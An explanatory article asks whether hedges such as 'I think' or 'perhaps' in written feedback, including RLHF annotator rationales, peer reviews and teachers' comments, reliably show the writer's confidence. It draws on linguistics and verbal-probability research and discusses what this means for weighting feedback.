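# Reading human confidence from hedging language in written feedback

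## Confidence, hedges and written feedback

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a writer's commitment to a statement, such as "perhaps", "I think" or "it seems". People use hedges wherever they explain a judgment in writing, including when peer reviewers give reasons for a verdict on a paper and when paid raters write notes about the answers of AI systems. If a hedge shows how sure its writer felt, then anyone who collects such feedback can measure confidence without asking for it separately, and can give firm judgments more weight than doubtful ones. Whether hedges do show this is an empirical question, and linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have each worked on parts of it.

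### What annotators do, and why they write

The raters are usually called annotators. A company or research group pays or asks them to judge items. An annotator may label a text (is this message abusive?) or pick the better of two AI answers to the same question. Such comparisons are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the success of the original ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers earn high scores. Comparisons also serve as tests. The public site Arena, for example, shows visitors answers from two models and lets them vote for one or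 call a tie.

NVIDIA's large public dataset, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, is a good example of annotators' work. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on over 40,000 comparisons, with three to five people on each. Each annotator chose one of six ratings, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid. They could not choose a tie or "I don't know". They then wrote one or two sentences to justify their choice. The developers averaged the three ratings that agreed best, and discarded the comparison if those three differed by more than two points.

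In most RLHF work, an annotator's written reason for a choice, called the rationale, never reaches the model. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets open to analysis typically hold only the prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the winner. Some researchers collect rationales for quality control. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators had to give the main reason for every choice in one to three sentences, which the researchers used for auditing and not for training. Others collect rationales to understand why annotators disagree. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected at least ten explained labels for each of 122 pairs of sentences. Annotators judged whether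 the first sentence makes the second true, false or neither.

More recently, researchers have begun to train on rationales, because a bare choice between A and B is easy to guess. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report that Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice for flawed reasons 26% of the time, and a smaller model 44% of the time. They therefore gave a model extra reward when its critique made the same main points as a human critic's. Human critiques are scarce, though. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had them for 12,000 comparisons and only the winner's label for another 48,000, so they trained a helper model to identify the points a good critique of any given pair should cover. Both methods draw on the points human critics made, but neither reward includes a term for how firmly the critics made them, so a hedge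 such as "perhaps" does not change the reward.

### The terms

Suppose an annotator has picked Answer A over Answer B and writes this rationale, with the hedges in italics and the booster in bold:

> *I think* Answer A is better. It **clearly** covers the visa rules, though the fee it gives *may* be out of date.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | A word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a statement | "I think", "may" |
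| Booster | A word or phrase that strengthens it | "clearly" |
| Epistemic marker | Any expression of how sure the writer is, hedges and boosters included | All three |
| Felt confidence | How sure the writer is, privately, that the judgment is right | The annotator would give A a 70% chance of being the better answer |
| Stated confidence | The rating of their own confidence that a writer gives on a scale | The annotator ticks 4 out of 5 on the form |
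| Accuracy | Whether the judgment is in fact right, where somebody can check | An immigration lawyer confirms that A is better |
| Weight | A number that sets how much one piece of feedback counts in training or in a combined verdict | The developer counts this choice as 0.7 of a vote |

The hedge "I think" applies to the choice of A, while "may" applies to the fee. The annotator could doubt the fee without doubting the choice, and simply counting hedges would not show this difference.

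Much recent research on epistemic markers concerns text from language models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) scores models' explanations of their moral verdicts using short lists of hedges, such as "perhaps", "might" and "seem", and boosters, such as "clearly" and "definitely". In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), researchers instructed models to hedge their answers, with at most one marker per sentence. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), some models' confidence in statements moved closer to the models' accuracy when researchers inserted "possibly". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) covers many more such studies, including one whose results suggest that models' confidence scores imitate the language of their training text rather than truly reflect uncertainty.

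Findings about machine hedges apply to people by analogy at best. A researcher can read the probability a model assigned to an answer and ask it the same question a hundred times, but can only learn how confident an annotator feels by asking. The reply gives the annotator's stated confidence, which is another report from the same person.

### From confidence to weight

A hedge can set how much feedback counts only if information about the writer's confidence survives three steps. The writer's felt confidence must influence the choice of words. A reader or a program must turn those words into a number, and somebody must turn that number into a weight.

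Annotation instructions and forms can change how much a writer hedges. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3 told annotators to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that..." and to open each justification by stating that one response was slightly better, better or much better. An annotator who followed them could be very unsure and show little sign of it. Forms can also add hedges. Jiang and colleagues offered "is most likely to be true" as one of the answers to tick, and one annotator who ticked it began the explanation with "This statement is most likely to be true because". That hedge repeats the form's wording, so it is weak evidence of the annotator's confidence. Even when the wording is left open, a writer may hedge out of politeness or habit.

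The later steps matter because small differences in the number can change a verdict. Suppose two annotators write "I think Answer A is better" and a third writes "Answer B is definitely better". With equal weights, A wins by two votes to one. If a program weights "I think" at 0.6 and "definitely" at 1, A still wins, by 1.2 to 1. If it weights "I think" at 0.4 instead, B wins by 1 to 0.8, even though the feedback is the same.

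Weights can also have nothing to do with confidence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes an average that weights each case by 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of cases its annotator has in that category, so that prolific annotators do not dominate. Discarding feedback in effect gives it a weight of zero. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for Llama 3, Meta's developers kept the pairs in which annotators had found one answer "better" or "significantly better" and dropped those with similar answers.

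### Three things a hedge might track

Meta's rule for Llama 3 used strength of preference, which is easy to mistake for confidence. For example, two answers might both name Canberra as the capital of Australia, with one adding a needless sentence. An annotator can be certain that the shorter answer is better, but only slightly, so confidence is high and the preference is weak. If two answers about the safe dose of a drug differ by a factor of ten and one is right, it is far better than the other, but an annotator without medical training may have only a hunch about which one it is. Neither confidence nor a strong preference guarantees accuracy, since the same annotator might feel certain and pick the dangerous dose.

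A hedge in a rationale might therefore track felt confidence, accuracy or strength of preference, and the field's vocabulary does little to distinguish them. By the definition above, the "slightly" in "slightly better" is not a hedge, because the writer makes a smaller claim but is fully committed to it. Yet Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe annotators who often chose "slightly better" as giving "hedged judgments", although their guidelines reserve that rating for differences that are minor or a matter of personal preference. The lowest step on Meta's earlier scale, in *Llama 2* (2023), was "negligibly better/ unsure", which merged strength of preference with doubt. An annotator who chose it might have studied both answers carefully and found them equal, or might have understood neither. For Llama 3 the lowest step became "marginally better", which removed the ambiguity but also removed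 the only place to record doubt.

The annotation form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) is a little better because it offers "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge" as separate options. However, the second option still combines annotators who are confident that both answers are bad with those who can't judge. Most datasets of human preferences don't even include an option for indifference, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025).

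In practice, stronger preferences are somewhat more reliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their judgments after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and their "slightly better" choices were the less consistent ones. Ten people is a very small sample, but Meta saw a similar pattern on a far larger scale. Its reward model for safety agreed with annotators on 94.3% of the safety test pairs they had marked "significantly better" and on 55.3% of those at the bottom of the scale, where chance agreement would be about 50%. So a word that tracked only strength of preference could look like a decent signal of confidence over a whole dataset, but it would fail on cases like the drug doses, where a mistake does the most harm.

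Accuracy is hard to measure because many comparisons have no correct answer. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, not correct. Researchers tend to measure agreement with someone they trust instead, usually themselves. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off when it recruited annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. But in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project in which people compared summaries of online posts, the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of the comparisons in one subset.

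### Correlation and calibration

Two common measures of how well a confidence signal works assess different properties. Suppose an annotator makes thirty checkable judgments, and a program estimates the probability that each is right from its wording alone.

| Wording | Judgments | Number right | Program's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "perhaps" | 10 | 6 | 50% |
| No marker | 10 | 7 | 75% |
| "clearly" | 10 | 8 | 95% |

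Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where one falls in a straight line as the other rises, through 0, where they have no straight-line relationship, to 1, where they rise together in a straight line. The correlation between the program's probability and whether the judgment was right is about 0.18. It is low, even though the words fall in exactly the right order, because each judgment is either right or wrong and most of the "perhaps" judgments were right as well.

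Calibration measures whether a program's probabilities match how often the judgments are right. Of the judgments that a well-calibrated program puts at 75%, about three in four are right. The program in the table comes close in the middle row, but its probabilities are too low for "perhaps" and far too high for "clearly".

A signal can do well on correlation and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Halving every probability in the table would leave the correlation at 0.18 but make the calibration much worse. A program that gave every judgment a probability of 70% would be perfectly calibrated on these thirty judgments, since 21 of them are right, but it would not help tell the right ones from the wrong ones. For weighting feedback, correlation bears on which judgments should count for more, and calibration on how much more.

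Annotators in OpenAI's summary project stated their confidence directly instead of through hedges, rating on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. People use such scales differently, so the researchers set a separate cut-off for each annotator, above which they expected that person to agree with them 80% of the time. They used only labels above the cut-offs to choose between reward models. In training, labels below the cut-offs were less useful than those above, but including them still made the reward models more accurate. This suggests giving an annotator's doubtful judgments less weight rather than discarding them.

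## What a hedge can mean besides doubt

Linguists have written about hedges since the early 1970s, and at first the term had little to do with doubt. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, used it for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Many categories have no sharp boundary. When the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider asked people to rank animals by how well they matched the ideal of a bird, robins came first, then eagles, then chickens, ducks and geese, then penguins and pelicans, and finally bats. Lakoff described such categories using fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. Lakoff roughly estimated that an American man of 5'7" is tall to degree 0.3 and a man of 5'11" to degree 0.8.

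In this account, hedges change the degree to which a statement is true. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true or nearly true. "A robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is fully a bird, and "A cow is sort of a bird" is false because a cow isn't a bird at all. Lakoff's list of hedges also includes "very" and "really", since they change degrees too, although most later linguists use the term only for words that weaken a claim.

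A degree of 0.8 measures how well a description fits, not the probability that it is true. Someone who has just measured a man at 5'11" knows his height and may still call him "fairly tall". Similarly, an annotator who calls an answer "sort of helpful" may be certain that it is moderately helpful. A program that read "sort of" as low confidence would confuse the quality of the answer with the annotator's doubt. "Slightly better" can likewise be misread as an unsure choice.

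### Hedges on the content and hedges on the commitment

Other linguists soon extended the term to phrases such as "I think". In *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) analysed how doctors in a pediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another, and distinguished two kinds of hedge. *Hedging*, a scholarly overview of the field, gives their examples. In "His feet were sort of blue", "sort of" is an approximator, which changes the content of the claim. In "I think his feet were blue", "I think" is a shield, which leaves the content alone and weakens the doctor's commitment to it. If the feet were a deep, unmistakable blue, only the second doctor described them correctly.

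Speakers can also shield themselves by attributing an opinion to someone else. *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?* (Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell, 2023) gives the example "everyone says you should stop smoking". The speaker may agree completely or privately disagree.

Someone reading feedback for confidence could count shields and ignore approximators, which would remove some of the ambiguity but not all of it. It would help with "sort of helpful". But the linguist John Skelton objected that the distinction seems "sustainable only in the abstract". A doctor who glanced at the feet in poor light, for example, might say "sort of blue" because they were unsure of the colour. The hedge would count as an approximator because it modifies the content, even though the doctor used it out of doubt.

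### Precision, self-protection and respect

Writers can use even a shield for several reasons. Hyland (2005) described three in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, drawing on interviews with academics and counts of hedges in journal articles. The first is precision. A biologist writes that X "may cause" Y because the evidence so far supports exactly that. The second is self-protection, since a writer who said "may" has less to retract if the claim is wrong. The third is respect for readers, who can accept or reject a claim and may resent an author who leaves them no room to disagree. Salager-Meyer's *I Think That Perhaps You Should* lists much the same three.

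Only a hedge used for precision is a straightforward report of doubt. Hedging for self-protection partly reflects doubt, because an unsure writer has more to fear, but it also depends on how much a mistake would harm the writer. A reviewer who is equally sure of two criticisms might hedge only the one that a powerful colleague will read. A writer can also hedge out of respect without having any doubt. Hyland adds that it is often impossible to identify a single motive behind a particular hedge, so a reader can't simply count the hedges meant for precision and ignore the rest.

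Counting hedges doesn't show how unsure a writer is either, because writers may also hedge to suit their audience. In 56 articles from eight disciplines, Hyland found an average of 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, or about 85 per article. Marketing researchers used 20.0 per 1,000 words and philosophers 18.5, against 9.6 for physicists and 8.2 for electrical engineers. Hyland attributes the difference partly to audience. Physicists write for people who share their methods and background, while marketing researchers can take less for granted and have to work harder to persuade. But Hyland also notes that researchers who study people control fewer variables and get more varied results, so some of the gap may be real doubt.

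The same difficulty affects a comparison of articles with university textbooks in three disciplines, where hedges were almost three times as common in the articles. Textbook authors do not have to win over sceptical experts, and they write mostly about things that nobody doubts any more.

There is better evidence that hedging protects people from blame when they are wrong. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, asked people to imagine two men in a pub estimating the distances to two nearby towns. Alfred says that one town is 50 miles away. Bruno says he thinks the other is also 50 miles away, but that he is not certain. Participants then learned that both estimates were off by ten miles and rated how right each man had been, from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely right). Alfred averaged 2.67 and Bruno 4.47. Their estimates and errors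 were the same, so the difference came from Bruno's hedge. Anyone who has noticed this effect has a reason to hedge even when fairly sure.

### Softened criticism

The best-known theory of hedging as courtesy comes from the linguists Brown and Levinson. It rests on face, the social standing that a person claims in front of others. Criticism threatens the recipient's face, and a hedge reduces the threat. Brown and Levinson treat hedges mainly as negative politeness, the kind that avoids imposing on people. *Hedging* points out that hedges also protect the speaker's own face, since a tentative critic risks less embarrassment and less anger.

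This theory predicts that people will hedge more as the news gets worse, which is a problem for anyone who reads hedges as doubt. A reviewer who is certain that a proof contains a fatal error has bad news to deliver, and so has a strong reason to write "it seems to me that there might be a problem here". A reviewer who is unsure whether a comma is misplaced can bluntly call it wrong without hurting anyone.

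Teachers' comments on essays are a good test of whether hedges signal doubt, because teachers often know quite well what is wrong. In *Sugaring the pill*, Hyland and Hyland (2001) analysed the written feedback two teachers gave students of English as a second language over a complete course. The teachers softened many of their criticisms and suggestions with hedges or questions, or by presenting them as personal reactions. They also used praise to soften criticism. Some students did not understand comments because the wording was so indirect.

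Treglia (2008), in *Feedback on Feedback*, found much less softening at an American community college. Two teachers there wrote 385 comments to fourteen students and softened 58 (15%), while 203 were plain directives. By Treglia's account, the teachers in Hyland and Hyland's study wrote 495 comments and softened 68% of their commentary. Differences in teaching style are a likelier cause of this gap than doubt, since one pair of teachers is unlikely to have been more than four times as unsure as the other. The researchers may also have defined "softened" differently.

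Treglia's students said that they understood softened and direct comments equally well, and nine of the fourteen preferred the softened ones. This doesn't refute Hyland and Hyland, who examined actual misunderstandings, because students who misread a comment may not know it. Both studies show that teachers soften criticism, but neither measured how sure the teachers were of each comment, so we can't tell from them how often a teacher hedged a comment without having any doubt.

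Research on tutoring comes closer to showing this. Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell (2022), in *You might think about slightly revising the title*, studied teenagers who tutored one another, and noted that tutors who have little rapport with their partner use hedges to tone down instructions and negative feedback. The recordings, totaling 60 hours, cover 24 Americans aged 12 to 15 who worked in pairs on algebra once a week for five weeks. In the version of the data that Abulimiti and colleagues prepared, 936 of the 6,562 turns, about one in seven, contained a hedge. Their example of a typical hedged turn is "I think you could add four to both sides", which a tutor can say while knowing that adding four is the next step.

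Abulimiti and colleagues also cite a 2017 finding by Madaio and colleagues that, when rapport was low, tutors who were confident in their skills tended to hedge more, and their students attempted and solved more problems. This contradicts the idea that hedges show doubt. A program that gave hedged advice less weight would have given too little to advice from confident tutors who were being considerate. Tutors who are confident in their skills will usually be confident in a particular instruction too, though the two are not quite the same.

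All these critics were addressing the person whose work they criticised. An annotator who finds fault with a chatbot's answer has no author to offend. If Brown and Levinson are right, annotators should soften their criticism less than teachers do, and their hedges should be a somewhat better sign of doubt, unless they carry over habits from politer settings. Peer reviewers are in much the same position as teachers, because their comments go to the authors.

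Readers have to guess whether a hedge expresses tact or doubt, and their guess affects how they interpret the feedback. In a 2006 study by the psychologists Bonnefon and Villejoubert, people imagined a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop a condition. Those who took "possibly" as tact thought the condition more likely than those who took it as real uncertainty, and people were more likely to see tact when the condition was severe. If readers of feedback reason in the same way, they will be more likely to dismiss a hedge as tact when the criticism is serious.

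### "I am 70% sure" and "there is a 70% chance"

A writer can also be sure about something that is itself uncertain. Suppose a tester runs a program 1,000 times and it crashes 700 times. The tester can write "There is a 70% chance that this program will crash" with complete confidence. A colleague who has only skimmed the code might write "I am 70% sure that this program crashes", meaning that the program either has the fault or doesn't, and the colleague doesn't know which. The first statement is about chance in the world, which philosophers call aleatory uncertainty, while the second is about the limits of the writer's knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty.

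Ülkümen, Fox and Malle proposed in 2016 that English speakers mark this difference with their choice of words. In Teigen and Juanchich's summary, "confidence" and "uncertainty" suit the limits of one's own knowledge, while "likelihood" and "chance" suit the variability of the world. "Certain" works for both, and the grammar shows which is meant, as in "I am certain", which describes the speaker, and "it is certain", which describes the situation.

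The choice between "I am certain" and "it is certain" affects the numbers people give. In a study by Løhre and Teigen, people predicting the winner of a sports event gave higher numbers in the personal form ("I am 70% certain") than in the impersonal form ("it is 60% certain"). The choice also affects listeners, though researchers disagree about how. Fox and colleagues suggested that listeners give more weight to the personal form, perhaps because the speaker takes responsibility for it. Juanchich and colleagues found that this held mainly for experts, and that people trusted non-experts more when they used the impersonal form.

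In feedback, a hedge should reduce a judgment's weight only if it expresses doubt about that judgment. An annotator who writes "There's a good chance that beginners will misread this answer" may be sure that many beginners will misread it and some won't. In that case, the judgment deserves full weight. "I'm fairly sure this answer is wrong" does express doubt about the judgment. Most lists of hedges would include both "a good chance" and "fairly sure".

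### When the hedge is missing

Boosters might seem a safer guide than such ambiguous hedges. Psychologists who ask people to rank expressions of probability usually find "certain" at the top, close to 100%. But they had rarely compared it with a plain statement with no marker until Teigen and Juanchich did so in nine studies with 2,784 participants.

In one version of the pub story, Alfred again says that the distance is 50 miles, and Bruno says "I am certain that the distance from Teeford to Downcastle is 50 miles". When asked which man seemed more confident, 58% of participants chose Alfred, as did 58% of a second sample. In another study, people read everyday claims such as "Jack owns two cars" and judged whether they would need to check them. They rated 64.7% of the plain claims as probably or definitely not needing a check. Adding a word such as "surely" or "definitely" lowered the share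 to 42.7%. One likely reason is that people usually vouch for a fact only when somebody might dispute it, so the assurance makes others wonder whether the fact is true.

The most useful results for judging a writer's evidence come from three short dialogues. In one dialogue, a couple wake in the night and one asks the other the time. The answer is "It is three o'clock", "It is certainly three o'clock" or "I am certain it is three o'clock". Each participant saw one of the answers and decided whether the speaker had checked or guessed. The table shows the percentage who thought the speaker had checked.

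| What the speaker states | Plain statement | "It is certain" or similar | "I am certain" or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The time of night | 70.0% | 38.0% | 27.7% |
| The temperature of the water | 33.3% | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| The alcohol in a local drink | 53.5% | 58.2% | 20.6% |

"I am certain" did worst every time. Teigen and Juanchich also gave the dialogues to 25 students and asked them to play the person who answers. Twenty chose "It is three o'clock" when they had a watch to look at, and 19 chose "I am certain it is three o'clock" when they didn't. In this small group, students mostly used the booster for a guess and the plain statement for a fact. However, they had only three wordings to choose from, and none was a hedge. If people without a watch could use their own words, they would probably say "about three, I think".

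Including "certain" made speakers seem more trustworthy in some predictions. Asked to compare two climate scientists, 212 of 323 people found the one who said "it is certain that" the sea would rise by 50 cm more trustworthy than the one who simply said it would. In a new sample, only 124 of 299 people preferred "I am certain" to the plain wording. People know the future is uncertain, so an assurance about it may be informative, particularly if it sounds like a settled finding rather than one person's opinion.

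Boosters can also change the content of a claim. People judged "Henry made four errors" to be mostly wrong if he had made five in a test, but were more lenient about "It is certain that Henry made four errors", apparently because they read it as "at least four". A reviewer who writes "There are definitely two mistakes in this proof" might likewise mean "at least two", because they are sure of two and suspect a third.

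Nearly all of these results concern readers' impressions of invented speakers, so they don't show that real people who write "certainly" are less sure than people who leave it out. They do undermine the assumption that a judgment with no marker belongs somewhere between "perhaps" and "clearly". Placing "perhaps" below an unmarked judgment looks safer. When Bruno said that he was *not* certain, 151 of 160 people thought Alfred was more confident. But a writer may leave out markers because they are so sure that assurance seems unnecessary, because they are in a hurry, or because their instructions forbid "I think", as NVIDIA's did.

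### One comment, five readings

Suppose a tutor reads a student's proof and writes, "You might want to check the second step." Taken literally, the comment is about what the student might want to do, not whether the step is wrong. Avci notes in *The Use of Hedging Devices in Teachers' Written Feedback* that teachers typically use "would" and "could" this way, to make suggestions or to criticise without being too direct. The tutor could have any of the following beliefs.

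| Reading | What the tutor believes | What would support this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | The step could be wrong, but the tutor can't tell | The tutor gives a low confidence rating in private |
| Tact | The step is wrong, and saying so would hurt | The tutor tells a colleague "step two is wrong" |
| Teaching | The step is wrong, and the student will learn more by finding the error | The tutor's own marking notes spell out the error |
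| Self-protection | The step is probably wrong, and a false accusation would be embarrassing | The tutor writes more bluntly when the comment is anonymous |
| Minor fault | The step is correct but skips a line | The tutor is sure of this and takes off no marks |

The private rating is the most direct evidence, and it does a good job of separating doubt from tact and teaching. It works less well for self-protection, because a tutor who fears embarrassment may adjust the rating too. To address this, researchers could plant errors in a set of proofs and have the same tutors comment on each proof twice, once to the student and once in a file that nobody else will read, with a confidence rating each time. Hedges that appeared only in the comments to the student would be due to the audience. If the remaining hedges were concentrated in judgments with low confidence ratings, they would be good evidence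 of doubt.

Most people who collect feedback can't run such an experiment, but they may have other comments by the same tutor. A tutor who writes "this is right" about good steps and "you might want to check this" about bad ones is probably being polite. If the tutor also writes "I think this part is right", they may be unsure about both. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it can be harder to be sure of an error than of a correct step, so the tutor may have more doubts about criticism.

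The rest of a comment is often more informative than the hedge. A tutor who writes "You might want to check the second step, because you divide by *x* and *x* can be zero" has found the mistake, while one who ends the same sentence with "because I couldn't follow it" hasn't. A program that scored only the hedge would give both comments equal weight.

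## How readers turn hedging words into numbers

Even when a hedge does express doubt, someone has to decide how much doubt it expresses before using it to set a weight. Psychologists have studied this step mainly through verbal probabilities, which are expressions of likelihood such as "likely" or "a good chance". They usually show people a phrase and ask what percentage it means. The average answers are fairly orderly, but individual answers vary widely. Nearly all of them come from people reading a phrase rather than choosing one.

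### Kent's table of odds

In March 1951, American intelligence officials told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped approve the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds it stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

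Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give hedging phrases fixed meanings. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but the evidence behind most estimates was too weak to support such fine distinctions. On their second attempt, they started from the numbers and used five steps between impossibility and certainty.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
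| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The margins leave small gaps, so no phrase covers 15%, for example. A bigger difficulty was that writers used many other phrases. Kent accepted "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", and hoped that "we think" would have the same meaning if it caught on. He grouped "perhaps", "might" and "may" with "possible". He gave "possible" no odds because he reserved it for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose chances nobody could estimate. A program that applied this scheme to feedback would put "we believe this answer is wrong" at about 75%, and would have no number for "perhaps this answer is wrong".

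The intelligence agencies never adopted the table. Some of Kent's colleagues thought it gave language a bogus precision, and people kept introducing new synonyms. Some of these came from the head of the CIA, whom no drafter could overrule.

David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, tested how much agreement already existed without a table. Wark sent a questionnaire to intelligence and policy offices, and 240 analysts and 63 policy officers replied. For each expression they picked a chance from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, or marked "Not Applicable". Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of them came within ten points of the most frequent answer. These are some of the analysts' results:

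| Expression | Most frequent answer | Analysts within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% |
| Likely | 70 | 83% |
| Seems likely | 70 | 80% |
| Might | 50 | 66% |
| Apparently | 70 | 58% |
| Believe | 70 | 55% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% |

The results for "seems" and "feel" were even worse. The analysts reached no consensus on either word, and at least a fifth said that no number applied. They agreed more on "seems likely", presumably because "likely" indicates a probability. This makes confidence in written feedback hard to score, because annotators and reviewers rarely write "highly probable" and instead write "I believe", "I feel" and "it seems", the phrases on which trained analysts disagreed most.

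### How well a word fits a number

A single percentage doesn't show how vague a word is. Someone who says that "probably" means 70% is unlikely to object to using it for 75%. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) therefore describes each word with a membership function, which gives every probability a value from 0 (the word does not fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). Lakoff used the same mathematics to describe how well the word "tall" fits a man of 5'11".

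Here is an invented membership function for one reader's "probably":

| Probability | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well "probably" fits | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

The values add up to 3.1, not 1, because they aren't the probabilities of different outcomes. The 0.4 under 90% means that this reader finds "probably" a rather poor description of a 90% chance, not that a writer who says "probably" has a 40% chance of being 90% sure.

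Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, give two ways to reduce the function to one number. The first is to take the probability that fits best, which is 70% here. The second is to average the probabilities, counting each in proportion to its fit. If *p* is a probability and *μ*(*p*) is how well the word fits it, the average is

Σ *p* × *μ*(*p*) ÷ Σ *μ*(*p*) = 2.24 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 72%.

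The two results are close because this function is nearly symmetrical. They can be far apart for a lopsided function, so the choice of method can change a weight.

Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) measured real membership functions in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*. They showed 20 graduate students wheels of chance on a screen. Each wheel was part yellow and part red, so the students could see a probability without reading a number. In one task, the students moved an arrow along a line to show how well a phrase described the chance of landing on yellow. In another, they saw two wheels and moved the arrow towards the one the phrase described better. In both tasks, a student's values in one session correlated with those in the next at 0.86 on average, so the students were not answering at random.

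The students did differ from one another, most visibly over "possible". The two tasks produced 40 membership functions for that word. Twenty-two rose to a peak and then fell, and nine had no sensible shape. Six only rose, meaning that "possible" fit better as the chance grew, and three only fell, meaning that it fit worse. The students therefore disagreed about more than the exact number. Rapoport and colleagues consider it "meaningless" to average membership functions from different people.

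A word can also cover a wide range of probabilities for a single reader. Wallsten and Budescu describe a study in which Wallsten and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability a phrase could stand for. The median gap was about 10 points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

### Steady averages, scattered readers

Despite such differences, averages over many people form an orderly scale. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people. It covered 35 expressions, each examined by at least four studies. The average readings ran from 7.24% for "impossible" through 50.05% for "perhaps" to 94.79% for "definite", with the other expressions spread fairly evenly in between.

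An average can make a strong word look weaker than most readers think it is, as the figure for "impossible" shows. Nobody can answer less than 0%, so anyone who departs from the literal meaning pulls the average up. Similarly, anyone who answers less than 100% for "definite" pulls its average down, and nobody can answer higher to offset that.

For 29 of the 35 expressions, results also varied significantly more between studies than chance would explain. The six exceptions, such as "remote" and "reasonably certain", had only four sets of results each, so the lack of significant variation is weak evidence that people agree about them. Vogel and colleagues call this variation a major limitation. The studies covered medical, financial and neutral contexts, and half of them used students.

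Readers can disagree widely about what a hedging word means even when the average reading is known precisely. The standard error of 3.57 points for "perhaps" measures how precisely the researchers know the average, not how closely readers agree. In one study that Vogel and colleagues cite, readings of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. In another, by Mosteller and Youtz, the middle half of the answers for "possible" ran from about 17% to 60%.

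Researchers nevertheless use such averages to translate between hedges and numbers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) merges several reader studies into one table, which lists "very likely" at 0.853 and "somewhat likely" at 0.590, and treats it as the human benchmark for language models. The three decimal places suggest far more agreement than readers have shown. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the averages from Vogel and colleagues to choose a hedge that matches a model's confidence. This use is more suitable because the model is writing for human readers, so the hedge should match how they will interpret it. Someone who collects feedback has the opposite problem, because they need to work out how confident the human writer was.

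### Context and direction

One reader may also give the same phrase different numbers in different contexts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises two well-known effects. People give a phrase a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. When events are equally common, they give the phrase a higher probability if the consequences are more severe. Tact may explain part of the second effect, as with the doctor's "possibly" in Bonnefon and Villejoubert's study.

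Because readers take into account how often an event happens when they interpret a hedging word, a program that uses their numbers could count the same evidence twice. Suppose a reviewer writes "this answer may be wrong" about two chatbots, one that often makes mistakes and one that rarely does. A reader who knows this might take "may" to mean 50% for the first and 15% for the second. If a program then combines those numbers with each chatbot's error rate, it counts the error rate twice, because the reader's numbers already reflect it.

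Phrases also have a direction. "Some possibility" draws attention to the reasons why something might happen, and "quite uncertain" to the reasons why it might not. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numbers. A program that converted the phrases to percentages would treat them alike, even though a writer who chose one was probably making a different recommendation from a writer who chose the other.

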